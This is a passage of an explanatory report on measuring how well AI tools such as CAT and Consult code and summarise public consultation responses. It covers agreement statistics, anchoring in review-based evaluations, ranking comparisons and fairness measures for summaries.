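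The example is realistic. McHugh describes a comparison between people and an automated method for spotting abnormal laboratory samples, in which raw agreement was 94.2% and kappa was 0.555. She argues that a laboratory director could not tell from the kappa whether the readings were good enough.

Kappa is also imprecise when a theme is rare. McHugh's method for a 95% confidence interval uses the standard error

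$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}}$$

and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. For the carers theme the interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.90. With 1,000 responses in the same proportions it would run from 0.43 to 0.65. A sample of 100 may be plenty for a theme that half the respondents mention, but it says little about one that seven mention.

### Disagreements that all go one way

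None of these statistics is lower when coders' disagreements run in a consistent direction than when they are balanced. Suppose two coders read 100 responses, and both find a theme in 30 and neither finds it in 40. If the other 30 are split evenly, with each coder alone finding the theme in 15, kappa is 0.39. If the first coder alone finds it in all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, because coders with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha stays at 0.40 and AC1 at 0.41. The second case is more worrying for someone looking for bias, because the first coder finds the theme in 60 responses and the second finds it in 30.

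Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, therefore test separately whether one coder assigns a category more often than another. In their example, two neurologists reviewed the same 149 patient records from Winnipeg. One classified 56% of the patients as certain to have multiple sclerosis, while the second classified only 30% that way. In a consultation, the evaluator can compare the number of responses that only the machine assigns to a theme with the number that only the person does, and repeat the comparison for supporters and opponents of the proposal.

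### The F1 score for each response

The F1 score from the test of theme lists also works for the themes of a single response. If *M* is the set of themes that the machine assigns and *R* is the reviewer's set, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{number of themes in both sets}}{\text{number in } M + \text{number in } R}$$

The Incubator for AI gives an example in which Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are on the reviewer's list, so precision is 1. Consult assigned two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. In another of the Incubator's examples, Consult assigns only A and the reviewer assigns A and C, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

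The evaluator then averages the scores over all responses, so a long letter with eight themes counts no more than a one-line reply. Swapping the machine and the reviewer exchanges precision and recall but doesn't change F1, so F1 works equally well for comparing two people. The Incubator treats the reviewer's labels as correct when calculating the scores, but acknowledges that they may not be.

If neither the machine nor the reviewer assigns a theme to a response, the formula divides zero by zero. The Incubator drops these responses because counting them as perfect matches would raise the average. The Department for Transport scores them as 1. For three responses that score 0.8, 1 and undefined, the average is 0.90 if the undefined response is dropped and 0.93 if it is scored as 1.

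The choice made little difference to CAT's results because such responses were rare. Dropping them would have left F1 unchanged in the blind test and lowered it by one percentage point in the live pilots. It could matter more in a consultation where many people write "no comment". If 300 of 1,000 responses have no themes and the other 700 average 0.75, counting the 300 as perfect raises the score from 0.75 to 0.825. If only one side assigns any themes to a response, the formula gives 0.

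F1 does not correct for chance agreement. Suppose each response to the road-charge consultation mentions exactly one theme, and for 60 of the 100 that theme is "less traffic". A program that ignores the text and assigns "less traffic" to every response gets an average F1 of 0.60. But unlike raw agreement, F1 is not inflated by the many themes that neither coder assigns, because it does not count them as agreement.

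An evaluator can also calculate F1 for one theme across all responses. For the carers theme it is 2 × 4 ÷ (7 + 7) = 0.57, which is close to kappa. F1 and kappa converge as a theme becomes rarer, provided that the share of responses on which the coders agree, among those where either finds the theme, stays the same. Averaging the per-theme scores gives a rare theme as much weight as a common one, whereas averaging per-response scores gives it very little.

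### Thresholds

Krippendorff's textbook advises researchers to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. For kappa, many researchers use verbal labels. Those of Landis and Koch are the most common, and McHugh's, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out in full, are stricter:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
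| 0–0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81–0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

McHugh's bands begin at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, a hundredth lower than the table shows. Agreement on the carers theme, at 0.54, is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, but it falls below Krippendorff's lower limit, and McHugh would have little confidence in any result based on it. CAT's blind kappa of 0.71 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on McHugh's.

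These thresholds are all conventions. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss the neurologists. McHugh and the Department for Transport credit the labels to Cohen, which makes them look older and better founded than they are. AgreeStat notes that standards of quality differ between fields, and McHugh wrote about health care, where unreliable data can lead to worse treatment. F1 has no settled threshold either. The Incubator cites one source that calls 0.8 to 0.9 good and another that accepts anything above 0.7.

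Vach and Gerke argue that it is a mistake to apply the kappa labels to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. They trace the practice to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. If the kappa labels were applied to AC1, the two coders who never found the carers theme in the same response would have "almost perfect" agreement.

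Measured agreement can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. In *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Liu (2026) had two people and four language models score 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons for how well speakers justify their claims, how respectfully they speak of social groups, and whether they engage with counterarguments. Because the scores are on a scale, Liu used versions of AC1 and kappa that count close scores as partial agreement. On respect, where about 90% of speeches got the middle score, AC1 between the two people was 0.94 and kappa was 0.25. On justification, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.12.

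Liu's plan named kappa as the main statistic and AC1 as a safeguard, but the thesis relies on AC1 because the scores were so lopsided. It reports the change and both sets of results. Its conclusion that the models could work as the only coder for justification and respect appears much weaker under kappa, which suggests that the two people agreed little more than chance would predict.

### What high agreement can hide

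Suppose a careful coder applies the council's list of four themes and finds that 60 responses support the flat charge, 30 oppose it, and 10 want a charge for each mile driven. The fourth theme, the cost to people who drive to work, appears in 20 responses, all from opponents. The tool gets everything right except that it records the 10 people who want a charge per mile as supporters of the flat charge.

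Each of those ten responses produces two errors, a missing label and a wrong one. That is 20 errors in 400 yes-or-no decisions, so raw agreement is 95%. Kappa over all 400 decisions is 0.88, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale and "strong" on McHugh's. The average F1 per response is 0.90. But the table now shows 70 supporters and nobody who wants a charge per mile.

Calculating the statistics separately for each theme reveals the problem, but only with some statistics. For the charge per mile, kappa and F1 are both 0, while raw agreement is still 0.90 and AC1 is 0.89. The overall figure is even less informative when the list of themes is long, because most responses mention only a few themes and every correct "no" counts as agreement.

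In this example, the tool's mistake at least shows up as a disagreement with a person. Suppose instead that two coders who both favour the flat charge read "charge by the mile instead" as support for charging drivers, and put the ten responses with the supporters. They agree on every response, so raw agreement, kappa, alpha and F1 are all 1. Their labels are reliable, in that another coder with the same outlook would reproduce them, but not valid, because they don't match what the ten people meant.

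McHugh interprets raw agreement as the percentage of the data that are correct, which is true only if coders are right whenever they agree. Training can make shared errors more likely when it teaches coders an interpretation that the written rules don't support. Choosing coders with different views on the charge makes a shared slant less likely to go unnoticed.

Repeated runs of one model are even less like independent coders. The Department for Transport describes a study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave the same label on two runs about 97% of the time, while trained annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time and crowd workers 56%. The 97% shows that the model's output is stable, but a model with a consistent slant would be too. The department also found that the model behind CAT assigned near-certain probabilities to its yes-or-no answers even when human reviewers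 thought the answers were wrong, so the probabilities could not be used to identify errors.

A majority vote corrects fewer errors when coders make the same mistakes. If three coders each mislabel 10% of responses independently, at least two of them will mislabel the same response 2.8% of the time. If all three mislabel the same responses, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single coder. Different models probably fall in between, since they learn from overlapping text. Liu describes the four models in the thesis as coming from four independent providers, but two are Anthropic's.

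### Disagreement as information

McHugh also holds that when two coders disagree, only one of them can be right. This is more plausible for laboratory samples than for free text, such as a comment about road charges. The Department for Transport writes that "experts legitimately disagree" about free text, and considers a perfect score unachievable in many cases.

In Liu's results for counterarguments, for example, the first coder gave the top score to 47.5% of the speeches and the second gave it to 1%. The first accepted any substantive engagement with an opposing position, even when the speaker only reframed it, while the second required an explicit rebuttal that named the position. Liu considers both readings defensible under the written rule. The disputed speeches shared a few patterns, such as answering an objection that nobody had voiced, and the four models also disagreed about these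 speeches. The first coder was Liu, who wrote the codebook, so a third coder would have made the comparison more convincing. But the pattern of disagreement suggests that the definition needs revising and that a better model would not solve the problem.

Coders sometimes disagree because the response itself is ambiguous. Suppose 12 of the 60 people counted as supporting the council's charge wrote that they would accept it if the buses ran later. Two coders count this as support, and a third counts it as a request for a different scheme. A majority vote records all 12 as supporters and omits their condition. Keeping all three coders' labels would show that 48 people supported the charge outright and that the classification of the other 12 depends on how one reads a conditional yes. That is useful to know before the council decides on the buses. Some researchers who build datasets for language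 models publish every coder's labels for this reason, an approach they call perspectivism.

Strict agreement thresholds can make a synthesis less faithful. A team that needs an alpha of 0.80 might drop a theme such as "distrust of the council", which coders may disagree on because people often express it through sarcasm, or merge it into a broader theme that is easier to apply. Agreement would rise, but the results would no longer show that people distrust the council.

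Some disagreement is just carelessness. McHugh mentions a study of bone density X-rays in which reliability coefficients for the same person's repeated readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. To separate carelessness from real disagreement, an evaluator can ask coders to label the disputed responses again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Coders who contradict themselves were probably tired or unsure. If the coders repeat their earlier answers and still disagree with each other, the evaluator can ask them to explain their readings, then either rewrite the definition or report the ambiguous responses separately.

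## Human panels as the standard of comparison

To calculate F1 or kappa for a tool, an evaluator needs human labels for the same responses, and there are two ways to collect them. In blind coding, people label the responses without seeing the tool's labels. In review, people see each response with the themes the tool assigned and correct any they think are wrong. The evaluator then compares the tool's original labels with the corrected ones.

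Reviewing an AI's labels takes less work than labeling responses blind. Consult's reviewers saw one response at a time beside a list of themes with tick boxes, and if they agreed with Consult's choices they only had to save them. Their corrections also improve the table that officials will use, whereas a blind panel's labels may be used only for the test. The drawback is that reviewers who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring.

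### How anchoring raises a score

Suppose a tool and a careful coder who works blind would assign identical themes to a share *a* of the responses. In review, the coder also sees the tool's answers to the remaining responses, and lets a share *s* of those answers stand. The share of responses that the coder leaves unchanged is then

$$m = a + s(1 - a)$$

If *a* is 60% and the reviewer lets a quarter of the other answers stand, *m* is 70%. If the reviewer lets half of them stand, *m* is 80%, although the tool is no better.

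Reviewers can have good or bad reasons for leaving an answer alone, but the evaluator sees only the total across all of them. Reviewers may have skimmed the response, or found the tool's reading defensible though they would have chosen another. The tool's answer may also reflect a point in the response that they would have missed. In that case, review produces better labels than blind coding, and the higher score is partly justified.

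Anchoring matters even more for bias, because it adds a tool's slant to the ground truth. For example, one tool recorded the ten people who wanted a per-mile charge as supporters of the flat charge. A blind coder would label all ten correctly, and the evaluator would count ten errors. If a reviewer corrects four and accepts six, the evaluator counts only four errors, and the corrected table shows 66 supporters and four people who want a per-mile charge. Any later tool that the council scores against those labels will do better if it makes the same mistake.

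### CAT in both designs

The Department for Transport tested CAT's theme mapping both ways. For the blind test, people had labelled the responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. For the review, social researchers corrected CAT's labels on samples of 100 to 120 responses to each of seven questions:

| | Blind coding | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
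| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement is in precision. On average, 29% of the themes that CAT assigned to a response were absent from the human labels in the blind test, compared with 4% in the review. We would expect anchoring to cause such a drop, since reviewers may leave a box ticked that they would never have ticked themselves. The reviewers did remove some themes on the grounds that CAT had read "too much between the lines".

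But the blind labels may also have been too sparse. For eight of the 11 questions, three crowd workers labelled each response, and a theme counted only if at least two of them assigned it. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing a point that someone only implies, at least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 22% of the time. CAT loses precision whenever it assigns a theme that only one worker noticed. The evaluator could check how often this happened by comparing CAT's extra labels with those of the outvoted workers.

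The difference between 0.75 and 0.93 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of anchoring. The two tests also used different questions, and blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions, a wider range than the gap between the designs. In the blind test, CAT applied themes written by people. In the review, it applied its own themes after officials had edited them, and these may be easier for a model to apply. The department had also upgraded the models and improved the method before the consultation on booking driving tests, which supplied six of the seven review questions.

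Two questions allow a closer comparison, because professional researchers labelled both and the department measured how well they agreed with each other:

| Question | Design for CAT | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport strategy, question 48 | Blind | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Survey of Kharkiv residents | Review | 0.75 | 0.92 |

CAT did clearly worse than people in the blind test and clearly better in the review, although people agreed with each other about equally well in both. The Kharkiv survey was the first live pilot, so the later upgrades don't explain CAT's high score there. Each kappa between people comes from only 50 responses, and one question may have been easier for a model, but the pattern fits anchoring.

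Something similar happened when the researchers checked each other's work without a machine. Two of them separately labelled 50 responses to question 48, and their reliability score was the 0.77 in the table. To save time on two other transport strategy questions, each researcher labelled one question alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. The score for both questions was 0.99. The researchers had more practice by then and the questions were different, but it is hard to believe they would have reached 0.99 working separately.

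The best evidence for CAT comes from the crowd workers. On all eight of their questions, CAT agreed with individual workers slightly more than the workers agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05 on kappa. The workers had not seen CAT's answers, so anchoring can't be the reason. However, their agreement with each other was only 0.34 to 0.54, a low standard. CAT's scores were much higher against the workers' majority vote, probably because voting removes many individual mistakes. On one question, kappa was 0.53 against individual workers and 0.83 against the majority. CAT's overall blind kappa of 0.71 is partly a result of comparing it with majority votes.

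### The Consult evaluations

The three main evaluations of Consult all used review. The table shows F1 and the share of responses with identical themes:

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer: F1 | Identical | Between reviewers: F1 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 60% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 64–69% | 0.74 | 55% |
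| DWP, health and disability benefits | 0.816 | 73% | 0.710 | 65% |

In Scotland, only one of the six expert reviewers assessed each response. Makinson and colleagues therefore compared Consult's results with an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers agreed with an F1 of 0.81 and chose identical themes 62% of the time. Consult did slightly worse than those reviewers, although the two evaluations used different consultations.

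The water evaluation has two scores for Consult because it had two groups of reviewers. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that the evaluation covered a sample of the responses, and that 48,345 of all 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. Campaign responses can be much harder to map, as the DWP results show, so the scores may depend on how many of them were in the sample.

The DWP evaluation was the largest, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. In the first phase, two reviewers checked Consult's labels on each of 17,000 responses, and in the second, one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other, and that Consult's mapping is therefore at least as good as a human process.

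That conclusion would be much stronger if the reviewers had worked blind. Both started from Consult's labels, so any careless change by one reviewer reduced that reviewer's agreement with both Consult and the other reviewer. If two reviewers each change the labels on a random 20% of responses, each still agrees with the tool on 80%, but both keep the tool's label on only 64%. The tool will then appear more reliable than the reviewers, whether its labels were right or wrong, unless the reviewers make many of the same changes.

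The DWP comparison also combines two phases. The 0.710 comes from the first and the 0.816 from the second, after policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes might also have helped people agree with each other, but the second phase couldn't measure this because it had only one reviewer per response. The confidence intervals around the two scores are narrow (about ±0.01 or less), but they reflect only the number of responses, not these differences in design.

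The reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, and responses that took between 10 and 20 seconds averaged 33 words. That is long enough to read the text, but it leaves little time to compare it with every theme on the list. A wrong tick is also easier to notice than a missing one, because the reviewer has to remember the whole list to see what is missing.

Still, the reviewers did more than accept what they saw. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, and they made an average of 0.4 changes even to responses they spent less than five seconds on. In Scotland, where the median time was 23 seconds, reviewers added 1,671 themes and removed 763.

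To measure how many errors reviewers miss, an evaluator can replace the tool's labels on a few dozen responses with clearly wrong ones before the review starts, then count how many the reviewers correct. If DWP's reviewers had let 30% of such errors stand, the formula above would give a blind agreement of (0.73 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or about 61%, instead of the 73% they left unchanged. The true figure might be lower still, because reviewers probably notice planted errors more easily than subtle misreadings.

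Consult's F1 on DWP's campaign responses roughly doubled between two phases of checking. The responses came through a third-party website and answered three questions about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and about support for sick and disabled people. In the first phase, two reviewers each checked 1,000 responses per question. Consult's F1 was about 0.46 with one and 0.42 with the other, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, a single reviewer checked 500 responses per question, and Consult's F1 was about 0.86. Using one reviewer instead of two can't explain the rise by itself, because both of the earlier scores also compared Consult with one person. Experts may have revised the themes between phases, since the campaign evaluation followed the same structure as the main one, but the Incubator doesn't say whether they did, or whether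 the model, the reviewers or their instructions changed. Consult scored slightly below human agreement in the only phase that measured it, though the Incubator describes the results as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass human agreement. If the themes did improve, two reviewers might also have reached 0.86 with each other in the second phase. The first phase does show that reviewers who see a tool's answers can still reject many of them.

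### The 83% comparison

The UK government reported that, in the water consultation, Consult agreed with "one or both of the groups" of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match because it was compared with both groups, while each group was compared only with the other. A coder who matched each group 55% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²).

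That calculation probably overstates a little how often a third human group would match at least one of the others. A response that is easy for one group is usually easy for the other, so the two chances are not really independent, and the true figure is probably below 80%. The 55% should instead be compared with Consult's agreement with each group separately. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's page of short summaries, reports that reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. Consult is still ahead, but by 9 to 14 percentage points instead of 28.

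If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, they also show where the groups agreed. The two figures add up to 133%, and at least one group kept Consult's labels for 83% of responses, so both must have kept them for about 50%. The groups gave identical labels to 55%, which leaves about 5% where both changed Consult's labels in the same way:

| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Both groups kept Consult's labels | 50% |
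| One group kept them and the other changed them | 33% |
| Both changed them and agreed with each other | 5% |
| Both changed them and disagreed with each other | 12% |

Both groups had therefore accepted Consult's answer for about nine in ten of the responses on which they agreed. Consult may have been right about those responses, or its answer may have anchored both groups. When both groups rejected Consult's labels, they chose the same replacement less than a third of the time, which suggests that many of those responses were ambiguous. If a third group labelled the same sample without seeing Consult's labels, the evaluator could see how often it gave Consult's answer to the 50%.

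### Whether the order of themes changes

The Incubator for AI also checks whether the reviewers' corrections would change how the themes rank by frequency, because it reasons that policy staff care more about which concerns are most common than about exact counts. Makinson and colleagues say they would worry more if the top theme fell to third place than if its count were 220 instead of 300.

They measure how many places each theme moves between Consult's ranking and the reviewers'. In the Scottish consultation, the average was between 0.4 and 1.25 places, depending on the question, and they describe the effect on the rankings as negligible. They use the second question as an illustration because it has the fewest themes, and none of its ten themes moved more than one place. The table shows five of the ten, with the last column worked out from the number of times reviewers added and removed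 each theme:

| Theme | Consult's count (rank) | Reviewers' count (rank) | Share of the reviewers' mentions that Consult found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 (1st) | 250 (2nd) | 94% |
| B | 277 (2nd) | 329 (1st) | 79% |
| C | 109 (3rd) | 142 (3rd) | 75% |
| G | 41 (7th) | 57 (7th) | 63% |
| J | 6 (10th) | 10 (10th) | 50% |

Two themes moved by only one place, but this changed which theme was the most common. Theme A led by 41 mentions in Consult's count, while theme B led by 79 in the reviewers' count. Theme J lost half its mentions but stayed in tenth place.

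The Department for Transport uses Spearman's rank correlation, which summarises the same kind of comparison in one number. If *d* is the number of places a theme moves and *n* is the number of themes, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the Scottish question, four themes moved by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/990, or 0.98. In CAT's blind test, the correlation averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.98. The lowest value came from question 48 of the transport strategy, where two-thirds of the themes had very similar counts, so small errors changed their order. A low correlation can therefore result from harmless swaps between themes with similar counts. The correlation can also stay high when the top of the ranking changes.

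Rankings are also a poor test for bias, because they can stay the same even when all the errors fall on one side. In an earlier example, a tool missed ten of the 30 opponents of the road charge, but the table still had supporters first, opponents second and people who wanted a charge per mile third.

For the DWP consultation, the Incubator excluded themes mentioned in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. The remaining 140 themes moved half a place on average. Only four moved more than two places, and none moved more than three. The Scottish test included all the themes, and in two questions a theme moved five places. The exclusion is sensible because a theme with 11 mentions can easily overtake one with 12, and an official learns very little from that.

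But the exclusion also removes minority views from the test. Several of DWP's questions had about 5,000 responses in the second phase, so the threshold was about 250. If 200 people described how a reform would affect a particular medical condition and Consult missed all of them, the test would not detect it. The average F1 would not change much either, since those people would be only 4% of the responses. If Consult's counts determine which themes pass the threshold, a theme could be excluded because Consult missed most of its mentions.

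Evaluators can avoid the problem of near-ties by not ranking rare themes. They can instead report how many mentions the human panel found, how many of those the tool also found, and how many others the tool added, as in the last column of the Scottish table. A random sample may contain too few mentions of a rare theme to support a conclusion, so the panel can also search the full set of responses for relevant words and label the results. This search will miss people who put the point in unexpected ways, but it gives the evaluator more cases.

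### Who sits on the panel

Policy staff know what the proposal means, which helps when a response refers to a clause or scheme without explaining it. They also know what decisions the department has to make. But they may have worked on the proposal, and in a review they may be checking the tool against themes that they or their colleagues approved. One of the Scottish reviewers said they liked Consult because it "takes away the bias" of people who project their preconceptions onto the responses. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it shows that officials are aware of the risk.

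Trained researchers usually have less at stake and more practice with codebooks. Crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but in the Department for Transport's evaluation they agreed with each other much less than the researchers did. However, the two groups worked on different questions, and the crowd workers sometimes had longer lists of themes. The Alan Turing Institute dropped 11% of one crowd-worker dataset because workers had failed attention tests.

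Training doesn't remove a coder's opinions. The evaluations of CAT and the Scottish and DWP evaluations of Consult do not report what their coders thought of the proposals, so readers can't tell whether those opinions affected the labels. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its analysts' unconscious biases could have influenced the human labels. It hid respondents' demographic details from the analysts, but notes that a person's wording can still hint at their age or background.

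The effect could arise with the 12 people who would accept the road charge if the buses ran later. Coders who favour the charge might count them as supporters, for a total of 60, while coders who oppose it might count only 48. If the council settles disagreements by majority vote on a panel of three, the total depends on whether two of the three coders favour the charge or oppose it.

To test for this, the evaluator can ask coders for their opinion of the proposal before they start and have everyone label the same responses blind. Each side needs several coders, because two individuals might differ only in how strict they are. The evaluator can then compare the difference between the two camps with the ordinary differences within each camp. If coders who favor the proposal consistently count about 60 supporters among the respondents and coders who oppose it count about 48, politics is a likely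 cause.

The same panel can make blind coding more informative by working in two stages. Each coder first labels the responses alone, and the evaluator saves those labels. The coder then sees the tool's labels and can change their own, giving a short reason. Suppose a coder and the tool initially agree on 130 of 200 responses, and the coder then accepts the tool's label on another 30. Blind agreement is 65%, and each of the 30 changes either corrects an oversight or reflects anchoring on the tool's label. To tell which, someone with the opposite view of the proposal from the coder can judge both labels for those 30 responses without knowing which came from the tool.

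## Comparing the mix of opinions in the source and the summary

F1 and kappa work when a tool assigns themes to each response. A prose summary has no such labels. Researchers who study automatic summarisation instead label each source contribution by the side it takes or its author's group, estimate how much of the summary reflects each label, and compare the proportions in the source and the summary.

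In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), Dash, Shandilya and colleagues applied this idea to software that summarises tweets by selecting a few of them. They argue that the selected tweets get far more exposure than the rest, so a group with few tweets in the summary loses much of its audience. One of their datasets contains 4,037 tweets about Claritin, an allergy drug. Women wrote 62% of them and mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations, which men did not. A summary made up mostly of men's tweets could leave out the palpitations even if every statement in it were true.

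When software summarizes by copying whole tweets, the evaluator can count them. A language model writes new sentences, so the evaluator first has to work out whose opinions each sentence reflects.

### Each side's share of the summary

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call a summary unfair if it underrepresents any group. They compare the summary's mix with a target mix, which can be the source's mix, an equal share for every group, or any other mix the user chooses. Their tests use the source's mix, because they think a summary should compress a text without changing its proportions.

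Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's share of the summary in three ways. The simplest method looks up each word of the summary in the source and credits it to every group that used it. The other two, BERTScore and BARTScore, use language models to compare the summary with each group's text, and the researchers convert the results into shares that add up to 100%.

If group *k* has a share *p*ₖ of the source and *q*ₖ of the summary, the Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries in which *q*ₖ is below 0.8*p*ₖ for at least one group. The 0.8 echoes a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in US hiring. The Unfair Error Rate (UER) measures how far the groups fall short, averaged over all *r* groups:

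$$\text{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\max(0,\; p_k - q_k)$$

A third measure, Area Under Curve, averages BUR over every threshold from 0 to 1, for users who don't want to commit to 0.8. The last, Second-Order Fairness (SOF), is the average distance between each group's shortfall and the mean shortfall, so it is low when the groups have similar shortfalls.

Only SOF bears on bias, and only if the evaluator first averages each group's shortfall over many summaries. When there are two groups, only one can fall short in a given summary, so SOF computed on a single summary equals UER. Zhang and colleagues report a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17 for one model on the Claritin tweets, so they apparently averaged first. Men and women were each underrepresented in about a fifth of that model's summaries.

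They tested nine models from 2022 and 2023 on six datasets. The table shows the range of BUR for eight of them:

| Source | Groups | Unfair summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Claritin | Men, women | 62–68% |
| Tweets about the 2016 US election | Pro-Republican, pro-Democratic, neutral | 79–87% |
| Yelp business reviews | Positive, neutral, negative | 36–46% |
| Amazon product reviews | One to five stars | 74–84% |
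| US Supreme Court hearings | 3–10 speakers | 95–98% |
| Public debates | 2–10 speakers | 84–91% |

The ninth, Claude Instant, summarised only full-length hearings and debates, and at least 99% of its summaries were unfair.

The source made much more difference than the model did. One reason is that every group has to reach 80% of its share, which is hard in a short text with many groups. To pass this test, a summary of the road-charge consultation would have to give at least 48% of its space to supporters, 24% to opponents and 8% to the people who want a charge per mile. If each sentence reflects one side, the summary needs at least four sentences, with two for supporters and one for each of the other groups. Zhang and colleagues also found that length mattered, with GPT-3.5's summaries of the Claritin tweets fairest at three sentences and least fair at one.

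Zhang and colleagues' comparison of human-written reference summaries with GPT-3.5's doesn't settle which are fairer, because the result depends on the measure. When they scored summaries by matching words, 95% of the human summaries for Amazon products were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. For Yelp, the figures were 68% and 21%. With BARTScore, the human summaries did slightly better than GPT-3.5's, at 92% against 93% for Amazon and 56% against 64% for Yelp, though by UER the human summaries of Yelp reviews were still worse. BARTScore's shares correlated closely with those of human annotators (about 0.91) on the Claritin tweets. Most of the human summaries were unfair under both scoring methods, so a good writer can easily fail a proportional test.

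### When many people say the same thing

A measure that expects a summary to match the source's proportions of positive and negative opinion might penalise a good writer for avoiding repetition. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a product with 67% positive reviews, which mostly make the same two points, and 33% negative reviews, which are spread evenly over four. A proportional measure would give a higher score to a summary that repeats a positive point than to one that uses the space for another complaint.

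Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks whether the contributors on each side have the same chance of finding their opinion in a given sentence of the summary. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into sentences that each state one fact, and the software removes near-duplicates. An entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that one text implies another, then compares every contribution with every sentence. A contribution's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the sentences. If *c* is the average coverage of all contributions, *c*ₖ is the average for side *k*, and there are *K* sides, then

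$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c - c_k|$$

Zero means that every side has the same coverage. To compare this with UER, suppose that all 60 supporters of the road charge expect less traffic and more punctual buses, all 30 opponents object to the cost for people who drive to work, and the other ten all want a charge per mile. Here is one summary:

> The charge would cut traffic. Buses would run on time. People who drive to work would struggle to pay.

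And here is another:

> The charge would cut traffic. People who drive to work would struggle to pay. The council should charge for each mile driven instead.

The scores below assume that the software matches every sentence to the right people. Lower is fairer on both measures:

| Summary | Sentences for supporters, opponents and charge per mile | UER | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
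| Second | 1, 1, 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first summary gives supporters 67% of the space and opponents 33%, close to their shares of the responses. Its only shortfall is the omitted view of the ten people (10%) who want a charge per mile, so UER is 0.10 ÷ 3. The second gives supporters 33% instead of 60%, so UER is 0.27 ÷ 3. The first summary therefore does better on this proportional measure despite the omission, although both would fail under BUR. Equal Coverage reverses the ranking. In the first summary, supporters agree with two of the three sentences, opponents with one, and the people who want a charge per mile with none, whereas in the second, everybody agrees with one.

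Equal Coverage looks at one summary at a time. Coverage Parity looks for a consistent slant across many. For each side, the evaluator takes the difference between each contribution's coverage and the average coverage in its own summary, and averages these differences over the whole collection. If *D*ₖ is the result for side *k*, then

$$CP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|D_k|$$

If a tool overrepresents supporters in one consultation and opponents by the same amount in the next, the differences cancel out and Coverage Parity is zero. They don't cancel out if it overrepresents supporters both times. The sign of *D*ₖ shows which side benefits.

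Li and colleagues checked the measures against people's judgement using 25 sets of Amazon reviews for which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed about GPT-3.5's summary. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary leaned positive, leaned negative or was fair. Their answers were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases and to the proportional measure in eight. Li and colleagues call this statistically significant, but a simpler test gives weaker support. If the two measures were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

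They also report that Coverage Parity correctly identified the favoured side in 95% of 5,000 random resamples, compared with 5% for SOF. If the resamples all came from those 25 summaries, which seems likely, the 95% figure estimates how stable one result is, and the resamples don't count as thousands of separate successes.

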